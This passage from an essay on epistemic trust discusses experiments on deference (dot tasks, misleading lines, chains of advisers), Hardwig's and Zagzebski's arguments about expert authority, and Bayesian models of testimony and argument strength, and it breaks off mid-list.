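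In one condition, participants did a medium-difficulty version of the task, and their partner had done the easiest version. In the first round, 72% of those whose estimate clearly differed from their partner's ignored the partner. By the last round, 85% adopted the partner's estimate. So people will defer to a stranger once they have seen that the stranger is much better than they are. But participants almost always ignored a partner who was only as good as they were, although averaging the two estimates would often have helped. Those who did the hardest version did not consistently defer to a more accurate partner who had done the medium one.

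Moussaïd and colleagues explain this with a model in which each participant keeps a running score $Q$ of the partner's quality. It starts at zero and changes after every round $r$:

$$Q_r = Q_{r-1} + e_{\text{own}} - 2\,e_{\text{partner}}$$

Here $e$ is the size of each person's error in degrees. Participants ignore the partner when the score is below 15, average the two estimates when it is between 15 and 55, and adopt the partner's estimate when it is above 55. The researchers chose these thresholds and the factor of 2 because these values fitted the data best.

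Suppose a participant is wrong by 60 degrees each round and the partner by 10. The score rises by 40 a round, and the participant defers after two rounds. If the partner is wrong by 30 degrees, the score never rises, although the partner is twice as accurate. A factor of 2 means that people count a partner's errors double, which resembles how Yaniv's participants discounted advice about historical dates.

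### Why deferring can be rational

In the dot task, participants saw the correct answer after every round. People seldom get such clear feedback about a physicist or a cardiologist, and often could not follow the evidence if they saw it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can still be rational to believe experts.

1. An expert has evidence that a claim is true, and a layperson does not.
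2. The layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has carried out the inquiry needed to get that evidence.
3. The layperson often cannot get the evidence independently. They may lack the time to collect it, the training to judge it, or even the ability to understand it.
4. If the layperson's belief were irrational for that reason, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. The more a culture found out, the less rational its members would be.
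5. This would be absurd, so a person can rationally believe a claim because they have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it.

Someone could reject the fifth step and accept that most people's beliefs about science are irrational. But Hardwig also compares the layperson with someone who refuses to rely on experts at all. That person could investigate only a few questions properly and would hold crude, untested opinions on the rest. It would be odd to call those opinions more rational than the beliefs of someone who listened to a doctor.

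Hardwig goes further and says that a rational layperson should usually not make up their own mind where experts have an informed view. A layperson can raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether those objections are good, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right. On this view, the layperson should let an expert overrule the plausibility check. This comes close to pre-emption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons rather than add to them.

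Hardwig allows two exceptions to deferring to experts. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement if possible. A layperson can also reasonably refuse to defer because the expert has something to gain, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Such doubts about benevolence can justify rejecting a claim even when the layperson cannot assess the expert's competence. Hardwig notes that they matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments whatever the motives behind them.

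Hardwig also says that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. A cancer researcher's studies help show that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer, and the case gets no stronger when a patient learns that the researcher has these studies. That seems right for someone who has already read the studies. But a patient who hasn't read them should surely become more confident after hearing what the researcher thinks, and it is hard to see why that isn't evidence. Hardwig says most of his conclusions would survive if he were wrong about this, as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

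The second premise is more vulnerable. Some philosophers, called reductionists, hold that people gain knowledge from testimony only when they have grounds for accepting it that do not themselves come from testimony. A patient may trust a cardiologist because the family doctor recommended her, and trust the family doctor because a medical school gave him a degree. Each of these reasons is more testimony. Hardwig admits that asking other experts only extends a person's reliance on experts, and that a layperson who cannot follow an expert's reasons is "in no position to determine whether the person really is an expert". He therefore seems to require good reasons that, on his own account, laypeople can rarely get without trusting somebody else. (Sperber and colleagues list him among the philosophers who treat trust in testimony as justified in itself, but his second premise asks for more than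 that.)

Hardwig replies that even a poorly chosen expert will know more than the layperson. This is reassuring only in fields where long study brings people closer to the truth. An astrologer knows far more astrology than a client but is no better at predicting the client's future. Hardwig limits his claim to questions that sustained inquiry can help to settle, but the layperson still has to recognise which questions those are.

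A track record can help laypeople decide whom to trust, because they can check results without understanding how somebody reached them. Someone who knows no astronomy can see that an eclipse arrives at the predicted minute, which gives them a reason to trust astronomers that does not come from testimony. A track record helps much less with claims about the distant past or the long-term effects of a drug, which nobody can check by simply waiting and looking, so laypeople need other ways to choose whom to believe.

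### An experiment with misleading lines

In their experiments on unintuitive beliefs, Mercier and colleagues gave people this kind of track record, then tested whether they could pass on what they had learned from it. The researchers wanted a task in which people would struggle to think of an argument for the right answer, so they showed pairs of squiggly lines and asked which line in each pair was longer. Most people choose correctly on five of the ten pairs, but on the other five the shorter line looks longer and most people choose it.

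After each choice, participants saw the answer of one or more people who had supposedly done the task before. They could then change their own answer before learning which line was longer. The researchers had invented these earlier participants and gave them one of three kinds of record. A bonus for getting at least nine pairs right encouraged participants to pay attention.

The tenth pair was difficult, and the source always gave the right answer. In a pilot study with 151 Americans, 71% first chose the wrong line.

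| Source | Record on the first nine pairs | Answer on the tenth pair | Share of those first wrong who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person (competence) | Always right | Right | 82% |
| One person (confidence) | Right six times when sure, wrong three times when unsure | Right, and sure of it | 58% |
| Seven people (majority) | Majority always right, though each person made at least two mistakes | Six of the seven right | 80% |

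Most participants gave up beliefs based on what they had seen themselves. Confidence was the weakest cue, perhaps because participants had to notice a pattern across nine answers, three of which were wrong.

The 80% for the majority in the line task contrasts with the result for the Linda puzzle, where news of a large majority persuaded nobody to change their answer. One possible reason is that participants in the line task had watched the majority be right nine times in a row, sometimes when they themselves were wrong. Another is that they probably felt less certain about the length of a squiggle than about a puzzle they thought they had solved. The studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell which mattered more. All three sources in the line task had a track record, so the experiment tested confidence and agreement only where people had already seen them lead to correct answers.

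The first main experiment, with 299 people in the United States and 304 in Japan, produced similar results. On the tenth pair, 78% of the Americans and 87% of the Japanese first chose the wrong line, and most of them switched, except in the Japanese group with the confident source. Over the ten pairs, participants in that group changed their minds 14% of the time when the source was sure and 11% when it was unsure, so they hardly took its confidence into account. Mercier and colleagues analysed this version of the task separately from the other two, and suggest that people in the two countries may express confidence differently.

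### How few people mention the source

Before revealing the answer to the tenth pair, the researchers asked participants to write an argument to convince another person. Participants could earn a second bonus if that person chose correctly or, in another version, changed their mind. Those who had just deferred could easily have argued from expertise by writing that the source had always been right before.

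Many participants didn't mention the source. The share who did exceeded half in only one group, the Americans who had followed the majority (57%). Some participants described the lines instead, including 24% in the United States and 11% in Japan. One wrote that the three longest lines in A seemed to equal most of the smaller segments in B. These people had looked at the same lines a few moments earlier and thought the other one was longer.

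Mercier and colleagues think that people may leave out the source because they want credit for working out the answer. They expected this might vary by culture, since Americans tend to value self-reliance and the Japanese may attach less shame to relying on others. The results do not support this. Americans mentioned the majority much more often than the Japanese did, and the two countries did not clearly differ with the other sources. Some of the arguments about the lines may also have a more innocent explanation. A participant who had just learned the answer may have looked again and found features that seemed to support it, without realising that they would never have noticed those features otherwise.

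People also left out the source with the Linda puzzle. They might mention it more often in conversation, where a listener can ask how they know. But Mercier and colleagues cite preliminary results from a similar experiment with indigenous people in Ecuador, who seldom mentioned the source even though they could talk to the next participant. They also cite research on an internet forum where supporters of vaccination argued mostly from personal experience, although most had presumably accepted vaccination because they trusted doctors.

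### Seeing expertise and hearing about it

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote the argument from expertise themselves. They recruited 306 new participants in the United States and 304 in Japan, who judged the first nine pairs without seeing anyone else's answers. On the tenth pair, they read an argument that seemed to come from an earlier participant. In the competence version, the writer explained that another person had been right on all nine previous pairs, even when the writer had expected him to be wrong, and would probably be right again. The researchers told readers that the writer would earn a bonus if the readers chose correctly, so the writer had no reason to mislead them.

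This argument described almost exactly what participants in the first experiment had seen, but it persuaded far fewer people. For the competent source and the majority together, the odds of switching were about 65% lower in the United States and 92% lower in Japan. Odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't, so if 80% switched after seeing the source's record, the odds were 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 65% would leave 58% switching, and cutting them by 92% would leave 24%. The confident source also lost influence, mostly among Americans, because the Japanese participants had largely ignored its confidence to begin with.

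Mercier and colleagues offer two explanations. People may respond more strongly to watching a series of correct answers than to reading a sentence that summarises it, as other research has found for decisions about risk. Or they may not have fully believed the sentence, since an argument from expertise requires readers to trust both the writer and the source the writer describes. The Japanese participants' larger drop would fit the second explanation, because surveys have found that people in Japan trust strangers less than Americans do. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the comparison is between groups recruited for different experiments. But the drop is large, and either explanation would make it hard to pass on a belief that depends on trust.

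### How far deference spreads

Moussaïd and colleagues tested what happens when people pass on a source's answers without any explanation. They arranged participants in 20 chains of six, A to F, who all judged the same cloud of dots. A had the easiest version of the task, and the other five had the hardest, in which only 5% of the dots moved together. In each of 15 rounds, B saw A's estimate and could revise their own, then C saw B's revised estimate, and so on down to F. Everyone saw the correct answer at the end of the round.

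If everyone had accurately copied a better predecessor, A's answers would eventually have reached F. B began to follow A after about two rounds, C was following by about the fourth round, and D by about the eighth. E and F rarely benefited. A's influence faded within three steps, even though A stayed accurate and each person could see exactly how well their predecessor was doing.

The researchers' model suggests two reasons why A's influence faded along the chain. People did not copy estimates exactly, so small errors built up. In simulations with only this effect, A's influence still reached about ten people. It reached only three or four when the model also counted a predecessor's errors double. C judged B only by B's answers, which were poor until B started to follow A. B then had to make up for those early mistakes before C would trust B, and D had to wait for C to do the same. Each further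 step took almost three times as long as the one before.

Mercier and colleagues attribute the fading to people giving too much weight to their prior beliefs at each step, and treat it as evidence of repeated plausibility checks. That doesn't quite match the model, in which participants lose trust because they exaggerate a predecessor's past mistakes, regardless of how implausible the current answer seems. People are also unlikely to form a strong belief about a faint drift of dots. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how slowly people build trust than about how they respond to a claim that conflicts with their beliefs.

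C also had no way of knowing that B was copying someone much better. If B could have said so, C might have started to trust B's answers sooner. An argument from expertise could help a belief spread further, but the line experiments suggest that many people would not offer one and that it would be much less persuasive when they did. A short proof can stay persuasive over many steps because each person who understands it can rebuild it. Trust probably works best when the source can reach people directly, since an appeal to expertise seems to weaken when others pass it on. A health authority on television can reach a million people in one step, provided they already trust it.

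### Knowing without understanding

A person who defers successfully ends up with a true belief and a good reason for holding it. That may be enough for knowledge, but Hardwig gives an example in which it seems strange to say so, because he would know something he doesn't understand. An eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig checks the physicist's credentials and believes him, but has no idea what a quark is or what makes a particle fundamental.

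Requiring a person to have all the evidence in order to know something also raises a difficulty, because scientists rely on one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 article with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, and a single group then spent about 60 more analysing a third of the results. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. By this standard, none of the 99 knew what their own experiment had found. Hardwig leaves his readers to choose between saying that individuals can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, and saying that only the team as a whole knows.

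Either choice leaves the individual without much understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills is writing about ethics, where a person might know from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong without grasping why. Similarly, a parent who has a child vaccinated on a doctor's advice may know that the vaccine is effective but be unable to answer a doubtful neighbour or say why the child needs a second dose. This may be common. Pfänder (2025), in *A cognitive perspective on trust in science*, treats it as a puzzle that people tend to trust science without knowing much about it.

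One reply to Hills is that people can also gain understanding by trusting a source, as long as the source gives them an explanation and not only a conclusion. For example, a biology teacher can explain how a vaccine prepares the body for a germ instead of saying only that vaccines work. The students take each part of the explanation on trust, since they have never watched an immune cell at work, but they can see how the parts fit together and use them to answer new questions.

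Hills can accept much of this, because the students still have to make the connections themselves. A student who memorised the teacher's explanation could repeat it without being able to apply it to a second dose. The Linda puzzle provides a little evidence for both sides. Most of the people who accepted the right answer on the experimenters' word alone could not then give a complete argument for it, but some could, perhaps because knowing the answer helped them find the reason.

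Mercier and colleagues point out that a belief should be easier to pass on when it comes with an explanation. They add that explaining it is often difficult in practice, because the listener needs a good deal of background knowledge. For example, doctors can usually explain a treatment to their patients only in fairly crude terms.

### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

Whether a person is told something or sees it for themselves also affects how they hold the belief. In *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, Sperber (1997) writes that people hold a reflective belief because of other beliefs, which either describe its source as reliable or give an explicit argument for it, whereas they hold an intuitive belief without this support. In a later post, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, he writes that people experience intuitive beliefs as plain knowledge of fact,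 generally without being aware of reasons for them.

Arguments and trust can therefore both lead to reflective beliefs. Someone who has followed the proof about Linda and someone who has taken the experimenters' word for it both have a further belief that supports the answer. Sperber's distinction also helps explain how a person can accept a claim that still seems wrong. A participant who switched to the right line may still have seen the other one as longer, but believed that it wasn't because of the source's record.

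A belief accepted through argument and a belief accepted on trust can be undermined by different things. A person who has understood the proof about Linda no longer needs to trust whoever supplied it. If the king had believed in ice on the ambassador's word and then caught him lying about something else, he would have lost his only reason for believing in it. If he had spent a winter in Holland and seen the ice himself, his belief would no longer have depended on the ambassador's honesty.

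## How far each route should move a sceptical hearer

David Hume gave the best-known rule for weighing a witness's word against the implausibility of the claim. He wrote that testimony establishes a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more likely that the speaker was lying or mistaken, or that the man had revived, and he would reject the greater miracle. Hume also thought that an Indian prince who, like Locke's king, refused to believe in frost had reasoned justly.

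In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024) applies Hume's rule to events that are merely improbable. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the condition and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 healthy people. Only about one positive result in a thousand is therefore correct. Hume's rule gives the right answer here, because a wrong result is far more probable than the condition.

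Hume's critic Richard Price thought that the improbability of an event does not weaken the testimony for it. If a witness is wrong one time in ten, he thought, a hearer should give any report from that witness a nine in ten chance of being true. The genetic test shows that this can't be right in general, but Price's view works better for lotteries. In another of Millican's examples, a newspaper reports the winner of a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and a careless clerk takes down the right number 99% of the time. The clerk is more likely to make a mistake (1 in 100) than any particular ticket is to win (1 in 1,000), so by Hume's rule nobody should ever believe the newspaper, even though 99% of its reports are correct.

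The rule goes wrong because it counts every mistake the clerk could make, instead of only the mistake of writing down *this* number when another one has won. A mistaken clerk has 999 wrong numbers to choose from, so the chance of that particular mistake is only about 1 in 100,000, far smaller than the chance that the ticket won. The genetic test can be wrong in only one way, so this distinction doesn't apply to it. A sceptical hearer therefore needs to ask how likely it is that somebody would say this particular thing if it were false.

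### A model of trust in a source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built this question into a simple model of testimony, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, later compared with people's behaviour. The model uses three probabilities:

- $h$ is the hearer's prior for the claim.
- $r$ is how probable the hearer thinks it is that the source is reliable. A reliable source, in this model, always reports the truth.
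- $a$ is the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway. An unreliable source ignores the truth, so $a$ is the same whether the claim is true or false.

A hearer can come to hear the claim in three ways. It may be true and come from a reliable source, which has probability $hr$. It may be true and come from an unreliable source that happened to say it, which has probability $ha(1-r)$. Or it may be false and come from an unreliable source, which has probability $(1-h)a(1-r)$. A reliable source would never make the claim if it were false. To find how probable the claim is after the report, we divide the two cases in which it is true by all three:

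$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,\bigl(r + a(1-r)\bigr)}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

The same method gives the hearer's new trust in the source. Only one of the three cases involves a reliable source, so

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

Suppose the hearer gives the claim a probability of 0.01 and is 80% sure that the source is reliable. If an unreliable source would make the claim half the time, $a$ is 0.5. Out of 10,000 such sources, each speaking about a different claim of this kind, 8,000 would be reliable and would make the claim only in the 1% of cases where it is true. The other 2,000 would make it half the time. The table compares this case with one where an unreliable source would make the claim only 1% of the time.

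| | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources who make the claim | 80 | 80 |
| Unreliable sources who make the claim | 1,000 | 20 |
| Probability of the claim after the report | 8% | 80% |
| Trust in the source after the report | 7% | 80% |

In both cases the hearer starts out giving the claim a 1% probability and the source an 80% chance of being reliable. When $a$ is 0.5, the report raises that first probability only to about 8% and lowers trust in the source to about 7%. When $a$ is 0.01, the hearer should come to believe the claim while still trusting the source as much as before.

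The king of Siam's reaction looks like the case where $a$ is high. If he was 95% sure of the ambassador, gave ice a probability of one in a thousand and set $a$ at 0.5, he should have ended up less than 4% sure that the ambassador was reliable, which is close to "now I am sure you lie". But setting $a$ at 0.5 means assuming that half of all unreliable ambassadors would tell a king that water can bear an elephant, which is hard to believe.

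### Claims nobody would make up

An $a$ of 0.5 suits a question with two possible answers, such as whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday, because somebody who has no idea may say yes about half the time. For a toothpaste advertiser, $a$ is close to 1, because the advertiser will praise the toothpaste whether or not it works. For an odd and detailed claim with no obvious purpose, $a$ may be tiny, because somebody inventing a story could have invented countless others instead.

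A reliable source makes the claim with probability $h$, and an unreliable one with probability $a$. Hearing the claim should therefore raise trust in the source if $h$ is larger than $a$ and lower it if $h$ is smaller. A hearer who considers only how strange the claim is takes $h$ into account but ignores $a$.

Adding detail to a claim usually lowers both its prior probability and the chance that an unreliable witness would happen to make it. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility by reporting something that is improbable only because it is specific, as in a fair lottery. Suppose a stranger says that ticket 4,172 out of 10,000 has won. The prior is 1 in 10,000, but an unreliable stranger picking a number at random would also name that ticket only once in 10,000 times. A hearer who trusts the stranger at 90% should therefore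 be 90% confident in the report.

If the person holding ticket 4,172 says that it has won, $h$ stays the same but $a$ changes. Suppose the holder is a friend who, if unreliable, would make this claim one time in a hundred. A hearer who was 90% sure the friend was reliable should now be only about 8% sure of the win and of the friend's reliability. The friend, unlike the stranger, has a reason to name that ticket. A motive to mislead can therefore make a source less likely to be reliable and also make one particular falsehood more likely.

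Hearers have to estimate $a$ from what they know about how people lie and make mistakes, and the estimate can be poor. The king may have thought that travellers often entertain their hosts with marvels. That would make it likely that he would hear some marvel, but not necessarily this one. He could still have consistently disbelieved the ambassador if his prior for ice was small enough. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of the claim would be only about 2% even if $a$ were one in a thousand.

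### Several independent witnesses

Several witnesses who agree can make a claim believable when one could not. The next table returns to the hearer who assigns 1% to the claim and 80% to each witness, with $a$ set to 0.5. It assumes that the witnesses have not spoken to one another and share no source of error.

| Witnesses who make the claim | Probability of the claim | Trust in each witness |
|---|---|---|
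| 1 | 8% | 7% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | 99% | 88% |

The first witness loses nearly all the hearer's trust, but after a fourth witness agrees, the hearer trusts all four more than at the start. McGrew describes this as agreement restoring the credibility that one witness lost.

Bovens and Hartmann found that when several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report can end up more credible than a more plausible one. They call the reasoning behind this "too odd not to be true" and discuss it in *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

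A police line-up shows how this can happen. Suppose one of ten suspects is guilty, a witness is as likely to be reliable as not, and an unreliable witness picks somebody at random. If one witness picks a man, the probability that he is guilty is 55%. If a second witness independently picks the same man, it rises to 93%. With a hundred suspects, the man is much less likely to be guilty at the start, and one witness raises the probability to just over 50%. But a second witness raises it to 99%, because two people who are guessing will rarely pick the same man out of a hundred.

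The calculation fails if the witnesses have discussed the case with each other. It also fails if one suspect looks like a criminal, since unreliable witnesses will then tend to pick him too. The calculation should count only the suspects a guesser might plausibly choose, and there may be far fewer than a hundred of them.

### Whether people revise trust and belief together

Collins and colleagues tested both directions of the model. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing several claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then learned who had made them and rated them again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On average, ratings rose by 1.8 points when the source was reliable and fell by 0.7 when it was unreliable.

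Another 131 people rated their trust in the source instead, before and after learning what the source had said. An expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids helps a cough, raised the rating by 0.5 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1. When the researchers repeated both experiments online with 79 people each, three of the four results held up. The exception was the drop in trust after unexpected claims, which was only 0.2 points, too small to tell whether trust had really fallen.

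The online participants may have found the claims less surprising. Before hearing the source, they rated the unexpected claims at 4.3 out of 10, compared with about 3 in the first pair of experiments. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, which is a stretch, and set $a$ at 0.5, the model predicts that trust will fall by about 1 to 1.3 points in the first group and 0.2 to 0.4 online. These predictions fit the results well, perhaps by luck, but the ratings also mean that neither group heard a claim anywhere near as implausible as ice was to the king.

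In a final experiment with 416 people, reliability was never mentioned. Some participants read that a speaker had told someone else something expected or unexpected. All of them then rated an unrelated claim by the speaker, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher after an expected remark than after an unexpected one, so people seem to revise their trust without prompting. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found that people at first trusted a source less when it supported an unlikely hypothesis.

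This habit could increase disagreement between people. Take two hearers who trust a source at 80%, with $a$ at 0.5. Before hearing the source's claim, one thinks it 90% likely to be true and the other 1%. Afterwards, the first should trust the source at 88% and the second at 7%, so the source's next claim will affect them very differently. Collins and colleagues point out that the sceptic can lose trust in the source just because it said something unexpected, without having caught it in any error.

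### What the model leaves out

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report can be worthless as evidence but never counts against the claim. Yet unreliable sources lowered belief in both experiments that measured it. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence for another model, by the philosophers Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be wrong more often than right, making its report evidence against the claim. Alternatively, because participants first saw each claim with no source, they may have assumed that it came from somebody sensible. Learning that a drug addict had said it would then only remove the belief that this assumption had added.

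Olsson and Angere's model also treats partly accurate sources more realistically than Bovens and Hartmann's. Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either always right or ignores the truth, so one proven mistake reduces trust to zero, even though a weather forecaster can be useful despite some mistakes. In Olsson and Angere's model, the hearer considers every level of accuracy, from always right to always wrong, and adjusts the probability of each as reports come in.

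Two models can agree on how far a hearer should believe a claim but differ widely on how far the hearer should then trust its source. Suppose a hearer starts with no idea how accurate a source is, then sees it answer eight questions correctly. In Olsson and Angere's model, the hearer should now expect it to be right 90% of the time. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source with $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$ is also right 90% of the time, counting lucky guesses. If either source then makes a claim with a prior probability of 1%, that probability should rise to 8%. But the hearer's estimate of the source's accuracy falls to 54% in Bovens and Hartmann's model and only to 83% in Olsson and Angere's. The drop from 80% to 7% in the probability that the source is reliable therefore depends heavily on Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that a source is either perfect or useless.

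The hearer also judges the source by beliefs that may themselves be wrong. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two ways to treat a source with no track record. A hearer can assume that it is right about two thirds of the time, or adjust that estimate according to how plausible its claims are. Adjusting gave almost no benefit in simulations where hearers started with no view on a claim and received ten reports about it from one source. These hearers also failed to detect a consistent liar, because they had begun by trusting the source a little and its lies all agreed.

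### How much an argument should move a hearer

For an argument, what matters is how probable the premises are and whether the conclusion follows from them. Suppose a hearer gives each of three premises a probability of 0.95. Each then has a 0.05 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of these, 0.15, so all three are true with a probability of at least 0.85. A conclusion that follows from them is true whenever they all are, so it must have a probability of at least 0.85 too. In general, if premise $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ premises, the conclusion $c$ must satisfy

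$$P(c) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This holds whether or not the premises are independent of one another.

A hearer who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.01 therefore has to change at least one of the four original probabilities, but logic does not determine which. The hearer could remove the conflict by raising the conclusion to 0.85, or could keep it at 0.01 and lower either all three premises to 0.67 or only one premise to 0.11. A hearer may sometimes be right to reject a premise because the conclusion is incredible. In the model of testimony, by contrast, $h$, $r$ and $a$ together fix a single new probability for the claim.

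The bound helps explain why the proof about Linda is so persuasive. Most people have almost no doubt about any of its premises, so the conclusion has to be nearly certain. With twenty premises at 0.95 each, the doubts add up to 1 and the bound falls to zero. A hearer can then find every premise very likely and think the conclusion is almost certainly false without being inconsistent.

### Long arguments

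Even if the premises are certain, the hearer may make a mistake in checking the steps. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and for each one the hearer has a 0.97 chance of judging it correctly, whatever happened with the others. The chance of judging all twenty correctly is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

If a hearer has a 97% chance of checking each step of a twenty-step argument correctly, and errors are independent, the chance of checking every step correctly is about 54%. So a hearer who has found no fault in the argument may be only slightly more likely than not to have checked it properly. The chance would be 91% with three steps and 22% with fifty. To reach 90% over twenty steps, the hearer would need to check each one correctly about 99.5% of the time.

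Real mistakes are seldom independent, because a hearer who misunderstands a concept may misjudge every step that uses it. If we know only that the hearer has a 97% chance of judging each step correctly, the chance that all twenty judgements are correct could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. A second reading helps if it catches mistakes the first one missed, but it adds nothing if the hearer still has the same misunderstanding. If rereading cut the error rate for each step from 3% to 1%, and mistakes were independent, the chance of judging all twenty steps correctly would rise from 54% to 82%.

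The probability that the conclusion is true can be higher than the 54% figure for the checking, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It can also be lower, because a conclusion that looked very unlikely beforehand is some evidence that the hearer has missed an error, much as an implausible report is evidence that the person making it is unreliable.

### When a source supplies a premise

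Collins and colleagues distinguish a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence from one that passes on evidence, such as a laboratory reporting a test result. The hearer has to consider how reliable the source is in both cases, but the claim being assessed is different.

Suppose a parent thinks there is only a 1% chance that a vaccine protects children, and is 80% sure that a doctor is reliable. If an unreliable doctor would have a 50% chance of saying that the vaccine works ($a = 0.5$), the doctor's bare assertion that it works should raise the parent's 1% to about 8%. Suppose the doctor instead reports that fewer vaccinated children fell ill in an outbreak, which the parent had thought 50% likely. With the same $a$, the parent should be 90% sure that the report is true and trust the doctor as much as before. If the vaccine's effectiveness follows from the report and two other premises,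 each of which the parent is 95% sure of, the parent should now be at least 80% sure that the vaccine works.

The comparison makes the argument look a little more effective than it is, because the parent's original beliefs were already inconsistent. Before the doctor spoke, the parent gave the premises probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, which require a probability of at least 0.40 for the conclusion, but gave the conclusion only 0.01. If the parent had already worked out what followed from these premises, the argument would have added nothing, while the doctor's report would still have been new information.

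## Whether one route makes the other unnecessary

A parent who accepts a doctor's report of an outbreak, and then works out what it implies about a vaccine, uses both trust and argument. Some philosophers think that a well-placed hearer could do without one of them. Perhaps it no longer matters who gave an argument once the hearer fully understands it, or perhaps the hearer's own reasons no longer matter once they have found a real authority.

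### Whether a good argument makes its author's standing irrelevant

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, argued that once you have a good enough argument, you can learn almost nothing more from its author's standing. In his invented example, Arthur hears two equally surprising statements about rocks. He assigns a probability of 90% to the one from Barry, a famous geologist, and 10% to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. He assigns 90% to David's, which comes with a detailed argument and references, and 10% to Ernie's, which is supported by an argument involving several leaps of faith.

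The difference between the two pairs appears only when Arthur learns more. If Barry and Charles then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry's fame should hardly matter. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David keeps his advantage, whatever those credentials are.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by screening off, in which one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant once the first is known. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the path is slippery 90% of the time while it runs and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and finding out that it is night changes nothing, because night affects the path only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks that truth affects expert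 opinion only through arguments. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. If so,

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, expert belief}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

The equation holds if Arthur knows exactly how good the argument is and the expert has no other information about the claim. Yudkowsky admits that this never quite happens. An experienced authority is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and may need decades of practice to judge a single step. He would therefore trust E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability, slightly more than himself on that subject, even if they both said the same thing. (He also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra settled the matter.)

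"Slightly" seems too little for most hearers, because Arthur knows only how good the argument looks to him. Suppose that half of all arguments of some kind are sound, and that a claim is true only if the argument for it is sound. An expert judges such arguments correctly 95% of the time, and Arthur and the expert make mistakes independently. Arthur has read the argument and thinks it is sound.

| How sure Arthur should be of the claim | If he judges 80% of arguments correctly | If he judges 99.9% correctly |
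|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the expert's view | 80% | 99.9% |
| If the expert also finds the argument sound | 99% | over 99.9% |
| If the expert finds it unsound | 17% | 98% |

Hearers can nearly ignore the expert when they can check an argument almost perfectly, as most people can with the proof about Linda once they have understood it. If they misjudge one argument in five, they should usually change their mind when the expert disagrees.

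The speaker's standing also matters when Arthur has to take a premise on their word, as the parent did with the doctor's report of an outbreak. Looking up a reference helps, but Arthur then has to trust whoever wrote it.

Even when every premise is true and Arthur can check it, the speaker may have chosen which evidence to show him. Suppose a company shows Arthur a careful trial in which its drug worked. An effective drug would pass such a trial 80% of the time, and a useless one would pass by luck 5% of the time. If Arthur had been undecided and the company ran only this trial, he should now be 94% sure that the drug works. But if the company ran twenty trials and would have shown him any that succeeded, even a useless drug would have produced at least one success 64% of the time. Arthur should then be only about 61% sure, although he has seen the same trial.

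A defender of the equation can reply that Arthur doesn't fully know the argument until he knows about the other nineteen trials. Yudkowsky includes a similar condition by having David and Ernie each say that their explanation is the best they could give to anyone. But Arthur has only their word for that, so he can disregard their credentials only if he first trusts them to have held nothing back.

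### Whether an authority's view should replace one's own reasons

Pre-emption is the opposite claim, that an authority's belief should replace the hearer's other reasons on the question rather than be added to them. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) restates this thesis from her 2012 book. She adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a legitimate authority's directives replace people's own reasons for acting. The review *Epistemic Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a companion thesis, that the hearer's reason does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed something else, the hearer would have had the same reason to believe that.

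Hearers still have to decide who counts as an authority. For Zagzebski, they should treat someone as one if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. Her main argument for pre-emption comes from Raz, and Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls it the track-record argument. It can be set out in six steps:

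1. The authority is right more often than the hearer about questions of a certain kind.
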